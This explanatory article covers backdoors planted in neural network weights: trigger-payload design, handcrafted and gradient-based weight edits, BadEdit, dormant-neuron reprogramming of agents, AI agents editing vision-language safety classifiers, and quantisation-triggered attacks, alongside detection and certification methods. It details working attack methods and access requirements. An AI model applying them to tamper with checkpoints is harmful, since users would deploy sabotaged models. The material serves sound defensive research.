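# Neural network weights chosen to cause hidden harmful behaviour: how they are made, how to look for them, and what testing cannot show

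## What it means to choose harmful weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a reply. It computes the output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A small classifier may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model may have many billions. Training normally sets the weights. An algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and it is usually a file that anyone can copy and run.

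Whoever produces or handles that file can also choose the numbers for their own purposes. A backdoor is a deliberately planted link between a trigger, which is an input or a condition on the input, and a payload, which is the harmful output or action that follows. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans", including the staff of TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of detecting them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how varied these backdoors were. Triggers included a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, a sepia tone over a whole picture and a short phrase in a question. One payload removed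 a zebra from an object detector's output. Another made a chatbot answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

### One function, many sets of weights

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full list of weights. The architecture (how many layers, how large, how connected) fixes the form of f, and θ fills in the numbers. In a simple network each layer computes

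a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} is the previous layer's output, W_i and b_i come from θ, and φ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each entry of a_i is the output of one neuron.

Someone who tests the network sees f on a finite set of inputs. These never determine θ, partly because symmetries let different weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. In the notation of *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), a two-layer network with weights (W₂, W₁) computes the same function as one with weights (W₂Pᵀ, PW₁), for any matrix P that reorders the neurons. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. With ReLU, doubling every weight into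 a neuron and halving every weight out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

Symmetries of this kind cannot add harmful behaviour, because they leave the network's output unchanged on every input. They do make inspection harder, since two checkpoints can differ in almost every number and still compute the same function.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), defines a "data-dependent symmetry" as a change of weights that preserves the outputs on a chosen batch of data without guaranteeing anything about other inputs. A test set is such a batch, so a change of weights can leave every test output the same and still cause harmful behaviour on other inputs. Ten thousand test images with ten output scores each impose 100,000 conditions on the weights θ. By a rough count, a network with ten million weights can generally meet all of these conditions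 exactly and still have millions of independent directions in which its weights can vary.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes this idea of spare capacity precise for two-class problems. One example is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of its inputs, when all real data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input has. Adding to w any vector at right angles to that subspace changes no prediction on real data, so an attacker can add such a vector and use a shift of the input along it as a trigger. For the general case, Manoj and Blum define "memorization capacity" as the largest number of separate regions, all outside the real data, that a classifier of the given type can label arbitrarily while still classifying real data correctly. They show that this quantity determines whether a learning problem is open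 to a backdoor in their setting, where the attacker poisons training data, and that some problems are safe because their capacity is zero.

Large networks have many neurons that contribute little, and attackers can use them to build backdoors. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found that they could manipulate about 90% of the individual filters in an image network with less than a 5% loss in accuracy. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors built into AI agents by reprogramming dormant neurons.

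### The adversary's problem

The adversary wants a weight variant θ′, an alternative set of weights for the same architecture, that passes for θ until the trigger appears. Let τ(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and t(x) the output the adversary wants. The task is to find θ′ such that

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for ordinary inputs x, and

f(τ(x); θ′) = t(x) ≠ f(τ(x); θ) for triggered ones.

Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) state the problem in almost this form in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, but also require θ′ to be close to θ. Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) call the difference δ = θ′ − θ an adversarial weight perturbation in *Dormant Neural Trojans*.

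A harmful variant need not be close to θ or agree with it exactly on ordinary inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets a looser condition, in which the user accepts any model whose accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. A variant that meets only this condition may still answer some ordinary inputs differently from θ, so a defender could expose it by comparing it with a trusted original (a reference model). Comparing the two on ordinary inputs would reveal nothing if they agreed exactly on those inputs. Often no reference model exists, because the supplier planted the backdoor during the original training and θ is only the honest model the user should have received.

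A network with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let x₁ measure how strongly a picture resembles a stop sign, from 0 to 1, and let x₂ be the brightness of one corner pixel, which in ordinary pictures never exceeds 0.5. The network computes

f(x; θ) = ReLU(x₁) + v · ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.5

and reports a stop sign when the result is positive. In the honest weights v = 0, so the neuron that reads the corner pixel is surplus. In the altered weights v = −4, and every other number is the same.

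| Input (x₁, x₂) | Extra neuron | Output, honest weights | Output, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (0.9, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

The two versions give identical outputs on every ordinary picture, because ReLU returns exactly zero and v multiplies that zero. When the corner pixel is lit, the network no longer recognises the stop sign. A tester who tried random values of x₂ between 0 and 1 would activate the extra neuron about half the time, so this backdoor is poorly hidden. If the extra neuron instead takes twenty pixels as input, each on or off, and exceeds zero only for one chosen pattern, a random pattern matches about once in a million tries. Each further pixel halves that probability.

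*PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar toy network, which converts four binary digits into a decimal number. Adding one neuron changes the answer for 1111 from 15 to 14 and leaves the answers for the other fifteen possible inputs unchanged. The new neuron, which has its own activation function, alters the architecture. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of TrojAI because a buyer can check the network definition fairly easily against published designs. In the two-input example, the neuron was there from the start and only a number changed, so checking the architecture would not reveal the change.

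### Attack, poison, edit or accident

A triggered failure can look much like other failures, and the differences decide where a defender should look for evidence.

An adversarial input does not change the weights. The attacker takes a model that nobody has tampered with and searches for a small change to the input that makes it err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as evasion. The result can look like a backdoor, because when a patch on an image causes a confident mistake, an observer cannot tell whether someone trained the network to respond to the patch or found the patch afterwards. To keep the two apart, the TrojAI evaluators had to make their models as robust against adversarial inputs as was reasonable. Prompt injection is a related problem for language models, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A defender who controls that text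 can try to filter the instructions out. With a backdoor in the weights, as *Lazare, veni foras* points out, harmless content can act as the trigger, so there may be no instruction to filter.

Data poisoning changes the weights indirectly. The attacker tampers with training examples, and the training algorithm then produces θ′. In *BadNets*, the classic case, Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs, to the training set of a traffic-sign detector. The resulting networks misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without these pictures.

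Somebody who selects weights directly does not need to poison the training data. Hong and colleagues distinguished the objective of a backdoor from poisoning, which is only one way to reach it. NIST calls an attack through control of the parameters model poisoning. Gu and colleagues had already allowed for a trainer who sets parameters by hand, although they relied mainly on poisoned data. Which work came first depends on what counts as choosing weights directly. *SNIFF* (2020) traces the deliberate corruption of network parameters through hardware faults to a 2017 paper by Liu and co-authors. *PoTrojan* dates from February 2018. Later that year, Dumford and Scheirer, in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, searched over altered copies of a trained network without retraining it.

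An audit of the training data can uncover poisoned examples, but it cannot detect an edit made directly to the finished weights file. Choosing weights directly also takes less work than poisoning, which *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) describes as more demanding because it requires repeated retraining. It now takes less skill as well. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a general-purpose language model a plain-language description of a backdoor and had it rewrite another model's weights, with no gradient training and no prescribed editing formula. The edited checkpoints produced the payload on 99.2% of triggered inputs on average, and their general capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies the same kind of editing when the editor is also barred from running the target model while it works.

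Weights can cause harmful behaviour by accident. Random errors in stored weights or biases can significantly degrade accuracy, according to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), but a general loss of accuracy is easy to notice. Shortcuts that a network picks up from its training data are harder to distinguish from sabotage. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a network that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Ordinary misclassification was also a major source of false alarms throughout TrojAI. Intent can't be reliably inferred from the weights, so finding a trigger is not enough to show that someone planted it. The difference may hardly matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, since an outsider can exploit a natural trojan too.

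### Access and measures

Black-box access means the judge can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means the judge can also read the weights and the activity inside the network. In the two-input example, a judge with black-box access could send 1,000 ordinary pictures and learn nothing, whereas one with white-box access needs to see only one number, v = −4. In a real checkpoint, that number would be among billions of others. NIST defines the same terms by what an attacker knows, and uses "white-box" only for full knowledge, including the training data. By that standard, most people who download a checkpoint fall between the two categories, because they have the weights but can't see the training data.

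The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If 96 of 100 triggered images receive the attacker's label, the rate is 96%. Hong and colleagues report rates of at least 96% for their handcrafted backdoors. The rate means little without a baseline. Garg and colleagues measured a 52% success rate when they allowed only tiny weight changes in a model that sorts film reviews into two classes, which is about what guessing would give.

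Other measures, such as true-positive and false-positive rates, describe the detector. Suppose a detector examines 100 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, and flags 90 of the backdoored models and 5 of the clean ones. Its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. This detector works well on a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models have backdoors, because most of the models it flags are backdoored. But if only one downloaded checkpoint in a thousand has a backdoor, the same detector flags about 55 clean models for every backdoored one it catches.

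Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, so the AUROC is 0.75. TrojAI made AUROC its main measure after an earlier one, cross-entropy, had led teams to spend their time adjusting how confident their scores looked. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks many models, but it doesn't provide a cut-off for judging a single checkpoint.

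### The order of work

The best first step in assessing a checkpoint is to establish who trained it, who has held the file since, and whether it matches a copy that a trusted party published. These checks take little effort, and a match with a trusted original rules out later tampering. Behavioural tests come next because they need only black-box access and catch problems that occur often enough to show up.

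The search for a trigger takes more computation. Its main technique, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the payload. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights runs faster, but it worked best on small models when a set of comparable models was available, and it was much less effective on large ones, which is a reason to run it after the trigger search. The weight analysis should come first when the examiner has the original model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from, because the difference between the two files is then small enough to probe directly.

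Repair is best left until last because it always reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean, and Reese and colleagues found no method that guarantees complete removal of the hidden behaviour. An evaluator who still has doubts can reject the checkpoint, or contain it by filtering its inputs and restricting what its outputs can trigger.

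## Finding a harmful variant close to a working model

An adversary who starts from a working model rarely needs to change its weights much to make it harmful. Each neuron adds up many products of inputs and weights, so a tiny change to every weight can change the sum a lot if all the changes push it in the same direction.

### Chosen changes and random ones

Take a single score, z = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x is the list of numbers entering a layer and w holds the weights that lead to one output. Suppose an adversary may change each weight by at most ε. Changing wᵢ by δᵢ moves the score by δᵢxᵢ, so the total movement obeys

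|Δz| = |Σ δᵢxᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |xᵢ|.

The adversary reaches this limit by adding ε to each weight whose input xᵢ is positive and subtracting ε from each weight whose input is negative. With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and ε = 0.001, the score moves by about 4.1, which is often enough to change a classifier's answer.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If the sign of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is ε√(Σxᵢ²) = 0.001 × 64 = 0.064. The chosen changes are 64 times as effective. When the inputs are equal in size, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so the adversary's advantage grows with the width of the layer. A model that tolerates random noise or rounding in its weights may therefore still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes.

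The same arithmetic explains how an adversary can leave ordinary inputs almost unaffected. Changes matched to one pattern act like random changes on an unrelated pattern, so an edit that moves the triggered score by 4.1 typically moves an unrelated input's score by 0.064. Real inputs are never completely unrelated to the trigger pattern. If an ordinary input agrees with it in sign in three places out of four, its score moves half as much as the triggered score. The edit also has less effect when the trigger controls fewer input values. With 400 of the 4,096, it can move the score by only 0.4 at this ε. Most of the effort in the methods below goes into finding directions in which triggered and ordinary inputs differ.

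Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, worked out the smallest edit to one layer that produces a desired change in output. For a single input, let a be the vector entering the layer and d the change needed in what leaves it. The smallest edit is

ΔW = d aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

and its size is ‖d‖ / ‖a‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of squares). In the example ‖a‖ is 64, so moving the score by 4.1 takes an edit of length 4.1/64, which is exactly what 0.001 on each of 4,096 weights comes to.

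The formula assumes that the later layers can be run backwards near the point of interest, which is not strictly true of large language models. It held up well in a small test, in which Evans and Tanner trained a five-layer network on a toy problem and searched for edits that would flip one answer, with a penalty on size. For the fourth layer, the formula gave a minimum of 0.104, and the search found a successful edit of 0.110. No successful edit in any layer was smaller than the formula's minimum for that layer. In a ten-layer network, spreading the edit over more layers reduced the total size needed. The mathematics also implies that the smallest edit that changes the output on k inputs has rank at most k, meaning it is a sum of at most k simple row-and-column patterns. A defender who can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones can look for such patterns.

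### What a certificate guarantees

The bound also gives the defender a certificate, a proof that no change of weights within a stated size can alter a model's answer on a given input. The certificate depends on the margin, the gap between the winning class's score and the runner-up's. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proves that changing each final-layer weight by at most ε can shrink the margin by no more than 2ε Σ|xᵢ|. The factor is two because the adversary can lower one score while raising the other. In the running example the limit is 8.2, so no such change can alter the answer on an input with a margin of 10. With a margin of 5, the answer may stay the same, but this is not guaranteed.

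The effect of a change in an earlier layer passes through each later layer, which can multiply it by at most the largest total of absolute weights entering any one of its neurons. Tsai and colleagues multiply these factors together and extend the result to changes in several layers at once. In a deep network the product can become so large that the guarantee covers only very small changes. Tsai and colleagues also mention an earlier certification method, from 2020, which needs an extra optimisation step and more computation.

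Evans and Tanner give a version that limits the overall length of the edit. Any edit Δθ that flips the answer on an input must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖,

where γ is the margin and L measures how fast the scores can change as the weights move. They tried it on one image and one network, an 18-layer image classifier with a margin of 2.55 and L of about 564. These figures certify every edit shorter than about 0.0032. Evans and Tanner then pruned the network, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights amounted to an edit of length 0.0020 and left the answer unchanged, as the bound requires. The answer flipped only at 17%, with an edit of length 0.0914, nearly thirty times the certified size. That gap doesn't prove the bound too cautious, because pruning makes no attempt to find the most damaging direction. A more serious weakness is that Evans and Tanner estimated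 L from the network's behaviour at its current weights. A true certificate would need a value of L that holds for every edit within the stated size.

Even a perfect certificate covers only the inputs that somebody checked. Certifying 10,000 test images does not guarantee anything about the next image, and the adversary designs the trigger so that the defender won't have an input that contains it. If the model already contains a backdoor, certifying it shows only that further small changes would not alter its answers on the checked inputs. A certificate that assumes a limit on each weight's change also doesn't cover an edit that changes one weight a lot, like the change from 0 to −4 in the stop-sign example. Certificates are useful when the defender has a sound model, worries about slight tampering later, and knows in advance which inputs matter.

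### From random search to optimisation

The earliest methods for finding harmful variants started from ordinary image and text classifiers. In 2018 Dumford and Scheirer attacked face verification, in which a network checks whether a photograph matches a claimed identity. They wanted the network to accept one chosen impostor as one chosen user while keeping its accuracy on everyone else the same. The trigger was the impostor's own face, with no added pattern. In each round, they made copies of the network with random changes to a small share of one layer's weights, tested each copy on a set of images and carried the best one into the next round.

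This search requires no training data and no gradients, the derivatives used in training to determine which way to move each weight. The attacker needs a copy of the model, suitable test images, and the ability to overwrite the model file. A couple of hundred rounds took 12 to 18 hours because every altered copy had to process about 10,000 images. Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of impostor and target on a 50-layer network. For 38% of the pairs, they found a copy that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time and kept its accuracy on other inputs within 1.5% of the original. For 15% of the pairs, the acceptance rate was at least 40%, and a few copies reached 75%. This modest success rate is consistent with the search's use of random changes, most of which cancel out.

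Any change to the weights changes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so a defender who recorded the original hash can notice the substitution. But Dumford and Scheirer warn that an intruder who controls the operating system could defeat this check by giving the checking program a preserved copy of the original file.

Garg and colleagues replaced luck with gradients in 2020. They minimised a loss with two terms:

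loss = (error against the attacker's label on triggered inputs) + λ × (disagreement with the original model on ordinary inputs).

After each step they pulled back any weight that had moved more than ε from its original value. Raising λ brought the accuracy closer to the original model's and lowered the success rate. The attacker needs enough computing power to retrain the model and, in these experiments, its training data. The table shows the results for two image classifiers of different depth on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

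| Largest change allowed per weight | 20 layers: accuracy | 20 layers: attack success | 56 layers: accuracy | 56 layers: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.5% | – | 93.3% | – |
| 0.002 | 86.8% | 18.1% | 89.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.005 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 89.8% | 99.8% | 92.2% | >99.9% |
| No limit | 90.2% | >99.9% | 92.9% | >99.9% |

The attack succeeded at a smaller ε on the deeper network, as expected if each extra weight adds to the total change that a given ε allows. The accuracy columns are more useful to a defender, because an adversary who keeps the weights very close to the original loses more accuracy, which a user with reliable benchmark scores might notice. The deeper network lost about four points of accuracy with the tightest limit and less than half a point with no limit.

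This method makes small changes to weights throughout the network, leaving each one close to its old value. For the deeper network at ε = 0.005, the length of the total change was 5.7% of the length of the original weight vector. Comparing the weights with those of a reference model would reveal the differences, but Garg and colleagues argue that a defender could mistake them for the rounding errors that appear when a model moves between machines or number formats.

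### Building the path by hand

Hong and colleagues observed that a defender can remove thinly spread changes by adding random noise to the weights or by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on clean data. Large changes survive this better but show up as outliers among the weights. Hong and colleagues designed their handcrafted backdoors to avoid both problems.

The attacker wants a path through the network that carries a signal from the trigger to a chosen label. Hong and colleagues first showed that single neurons can act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", which can in principle be combined to express any condition. Because a trained network must still perform its original task, the attacker looks for neurons that the task can do without and strengthens their response to the trigger until their activity on triggered and clean inputs hardly overlaps.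 Finally, the attacker connects these neurons to the target label's score. In an image network, a good starting point for the path is a filter containing the same pattern as the trigger, because it responds strongly when that pattern appears.

The attacker needs full access to the weights and between 50 and 250 sample inputs of roughly the right kind, but not the training data. Building the backdoor took a few minutes for the simpler networks and about an hour for a large face-recognition model. In one comparison, the handcrafted attack reached 100% success with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most.

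Hong and colleagues kept the new filter weights below the largest existing weight in each layer, and found that a statistical outlier test had difficulty identifying the altered models. Adding noise or clipping the weights left the backdoors more than 98% effective. The remaining trace in the file is a small group of neurons that respond to the trigger and do little else. They are hard to recognise without knowing the trigger, because clean networks also contain neurons that respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns.

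From this, Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows a defence can build around it, so they do not believe any defence can stop arbitrary backdoors. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program, where scanners catch known patterns but are not guaranteed to find new ones. The analogy does not prove their claim. They also accept that for any single backdoored network, some detector exists that would catch it, so partial success remains possible. They suggest asking the supplier for cryptographic proof that the training followed an agreed procedure.

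### Editing a layer as a memory

Researchers originally developed model editing to correct individual facts in a language model without retraining it. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used the technique to plant backdoors.

Model editing treats a feed-forward layer, one of the repeated building blocks of a language model, as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the vector that represents some piece of context, such as "the CEO of Apple". Multiplying it by the layer's weights gives a value v = Wk, which steers the model towards the name that follows. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds keys that represent the trigger and values that lead to the payload. The objective is an edit Δ that makes

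‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

as small as possible. K and V hold the existing memories, and K_b and V_b hold the backdoor's. The first term protects what the model already does, while the second installs the new behaviour.

The solution shows why rare words make good triggers. For a single trigger key k, the edit produces a fraction s/(1 + s) of the desired change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k and C summarises the keys that the layer ordinarily receives. When k points in a direction that is rare in ordinary text, s is large, so the edit works almost fully on the trigger and hardly affects anything else. A trigger's key varies with the sentence around it, so Li and colleagues used several keys from different sentences. They also added a second correction, computed from clean versions of the same sentences, to protect normal performance.

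The attacker needs a clean copy of the model and, in these experiments, 15 sample texts. Planting a backdoor took 120 seconds on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 380 seconds on GPT-J, which has 6 billion. In both models, every triggered input in the sentiment classification test produced the payload. GPT-2-XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 44.3. Poisoning GPT-2-XL conventionally, with 67,349 examples, took over two hours and cut its performance on that test by 29%. Results were a little weaker when the payload was free text. A backdoor that made the model reply negatively on any topic worked 96% to 97% of the time, and 82% to 84% after further training to follow instructions.

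The edit leaves a more compact trace than Garg and colleagues' method does. It changes about 31 million parameters in GPT-2-XL, or 2% of the total, all in three neighbouring layers. Because Li and colleagues built it from a few dozen keys, it also has the low rank that Evans and Tanner's analysis predicts for small edits. A defender with a reference model could see this pattern by subtracting one checkpoint from the other. Without a reference model, it is hard to guess which layers were edited, since edits in a wide band of middle layers succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

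Li and colleagues' two models are old and small by current standards, and the earlier experiments used even smaller ones. This work shows how the methods developed, but it doesn't establish how easily someone could alter a current AI agent.

### Reprogramming dormant neurons

The Microsoft experiments in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) used a method called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten neurons in the last feed-forward layer of a language model. The model acts as an agent, reading files and running commands for a user.

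Each neuron in such a layer has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine which tokens (words or pieces of words) it then makes more likely. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. In two of the models, switching off 128 of them together changed the predictions by less than 0.001 on average in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lazarus gives new weights to one dormant neuron for each token of the payload. Each of these neurons is meant to become active only after the trigger and the earlier payload tokens have appeared. A payload of a few tokens can do serious harm, because an agent may execute it as a command, and a short command can fetch a longer program.

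A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which one neuron per token is enough. The main condition is that the model's internal activity separates triggered contexts from ordinary ones by a clear margin. The theorem also bounds the side effects. The average shift in next-token probabilities is at most √(κ/2) plus an amount the attacker can make as small as desired, where κ is the KL divergence caused by switching the chosen neurons off. For κ = 0.001, the first part is about 2.2 percentage points. This guarantee has the same weakness as the defender's certificates, since it covers only the ordinary contexts the attacker included in the calculation.

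An attacker needs write access to the checkpoint, the ability to run the model, and a short round of training confined to the altered neurons. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters built for terminal work, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 recorded examples. The edited model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases. The payload never appeared in more than 2,000 ordinary test cases without the trigger. If those cases were independent, that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 700, so an agent that runs all day might eventually produce the payload without the trigger.

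Results on Qwen3.6-27B were weaker, although the paper's abstract describes that model as equally vulnerable. The success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. In a harder test on the same model, a single edit had to produce the payload in the command format that each of three agent programs expected. It succeeded in 26% to 75% of cases, and in 40% for the one program whose format was not in the training examples.

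The researchers also tested Qwen3.6-27B on ordinary tasks before and after editing, using AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. One edited version had its trigger in the user's request, and the other had it in text that appears while the agent works.

| Test | Original | Trigger in request | Trigger during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
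| AIME 2025, best of eight | 76.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2026, one attempt | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2026, best of eight | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Nine of the ten edited scores are lower than the original and one is equal, so the edits probably do some damage, but too little to be a reliable warning. The Terminal-Bench gap is four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, and could easily be due to chance. Someone who downloaded only the edited checkpoint would also have no original score for comparison.

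The researchers measured the success rates on recorded contexts. For each payload token, they gave the model the text of an earlier session and the preceding payload tokens, then checked whether it predicted that token. An agent acting freely may phrase things differently and never reach the recorded situation. The researchers call for tests in which triggered models generate text and act freely, to establish whether the findings extend to complete attacks. The rates are good evidence that the weights contain a working link from trigger to payload, but weaker evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

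The edit changes a few weight vectors in one layer a great deal and leaves the rest of the file identical, the opposite of the small, widespread changes made by Garg and colleagues. This pattern often makes the edit detectable even without a reference model.

### Leaving the work to AI agents

Lazarus grew out of an idea that Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Opus 4.5, discovered in February 2026. By November, researchers could delegate most of the work to such an agent. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to put backdoors into vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. The agents were not allowed to use training, gradients or automated search. They worked offline with a small set of sample images and had to design both the edit and a visual trigger too faint for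 people to notice. A separate program tested each attempt on images the agents could not see and returned only overall scores.

Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor had to make them classify an unsafe image as safe. The agents completed five of six runs on these models, and Anthropic's safety filter stopped the sixth. In the completed runs, the backdoors succeeded 93% to 100% of the time across three public test sets. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than two percentage points. The backdoors also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation policies that the agents had not seen.

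Two other models read text in images, and the backdoor had to make them return a fixed wrong answer. It succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The lowest rate came from a set of scanned receipts, where the trigger often failed to produce the exact answer on tall, narrow images. Whenever the edited model missed the exact answer, it still gave a corrupted one.

Each completed run cost less than $30 in fees for the agent. The screening-model runs took 1 to 2.5 hours. The finished edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of a model's weights, a far smaller share than in *BadEdit*. Dabholkar and colleagues credit Takehi and co-authors with introducing this kind of editing by a language model. Takehi and co-authors used it to improve another model's mathematics, and others then used it to plant backdoors. The new results extend it to vision-language models and to triggers hidden in images, which earlier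 work had found less stable than triggers in text.

The agents' logs show that they often repurposed inactive or weakly active neurons, as Lazarus does, and built a path from a trigger detector to the output, much like the one Hong and colleagues built by hand. Their designs varied. On the same screening model, one agent altered the final layer to favour the answer "safe", while the other altered the part that processes images, so that the rest of the model received a picture containing the trigger as if it were blank and grey. A defender who inspected only the final layer would have missed the second edit.

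Dabholkar and colleagues then gave an agent read-only access to the weights. It had no clean copy for comparison and was not allowed to run the model. It flagged all seven altered models from the completed runs and no clean ones. With so few altered models, an auditor that catches only two in three would still find them all about 6% of the time. The attackers also had not been told to hide their edits from someone reading the weights.

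## Variants that become harmful only after compression, adaptation or a memory fault

In every attack described so far, the harmful weights are in the file that a defender can download and test. But between testing a model and using it, people often compress it to fit smaller hardware, fine-tune it on their own data, or attach an adapter (a small add-on set of weights). A memory fault can also flip a bit in the running copy, so that it differs from the file on disk. An adversary who can predict or cause such a change can supply weights that behave well until it happens.

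### How rounding can hide a harmful model

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so that it takes up 8, 4 or 2 bits instead of 16 or 32. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, then 0.249 rounds to 0.2 and 0.251 rounds to 0.3, although they differ by only 0.002. Every value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so a weight can move anywhere in that range without changing the rounded copy.

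An adversary can exploit the fact that different weights can round to the same value. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and triggers a harmful output when its weighted sum exceeds 28. The adversary first builds a harmful model in which each of the neuron's weights is 0.3, so the sum is 30. They then lower each weight to 0.26, which reduces the sum to 26 and removes the harmful output, so the full-precision model passes its tests. When a user rounds the weights to one decimal place, each becomes 0.3 again, the sum rises to 30, and the harmful output returns.

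Honest rounding rarely does this, because its errors mostly cancel, as random changes to weights do. Here they all have the same sign.

Attacks on real models follow the same steps but use training instead of arithmetic. The attacker trains a harmful model, works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and then trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. Other researchers had used this method on image classifiers before Egashira and co-authors applied it to language models in 2024. Rounding acts as the trigger, so the harmful behaviour can appear on ordinary prompts.

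*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two full-precision models can behave differently even when their rounded copies are identical. The proof changes one weight within the range of values that round to the same number, which alters the full-precision output but not the rounded copy. Good behaviour at full precision therefore does not guarantee good behaviour after rounding.

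### Attacks on widely used formats

The 2024 attack worked on simple quantisers, for which an attacker can calculate each weight's range exactly. GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers, offers more elaborate quantisers called k-quants. These fit a separate grid to each small block of weights to keep the rounding error low. Moving one weight can shift the grid for its neighbours, so an attacker cannot calculate the ranges exactly.

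Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are enough. These ranges let most weights move only towards their rounded values, which usually leaves the rounding unchanged. On simpler quantisers, where the researchers could compare the two, the approximate ranges were three to four times narrower than the exact ones but still wide enough to hide the harmful behaviour.

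They tested three payloads on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers. Each row of the table shows the rates for an attack on one format, written as before rounding → after rounding.

| Bits per weight | Code with no detected flaw | Harmless requests refused | Answers naming McDonald's |
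|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not rounded | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100.0% → 19.9% | 1.5% → 29.3% | 0.7% → 48.5% |
| 3 | 100.0% → 13.5% | 1.7% → 25.3% | 0.6% → 78.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% → 20.0% | 1.4% → 24.2% | 0.6% → 86.9% |
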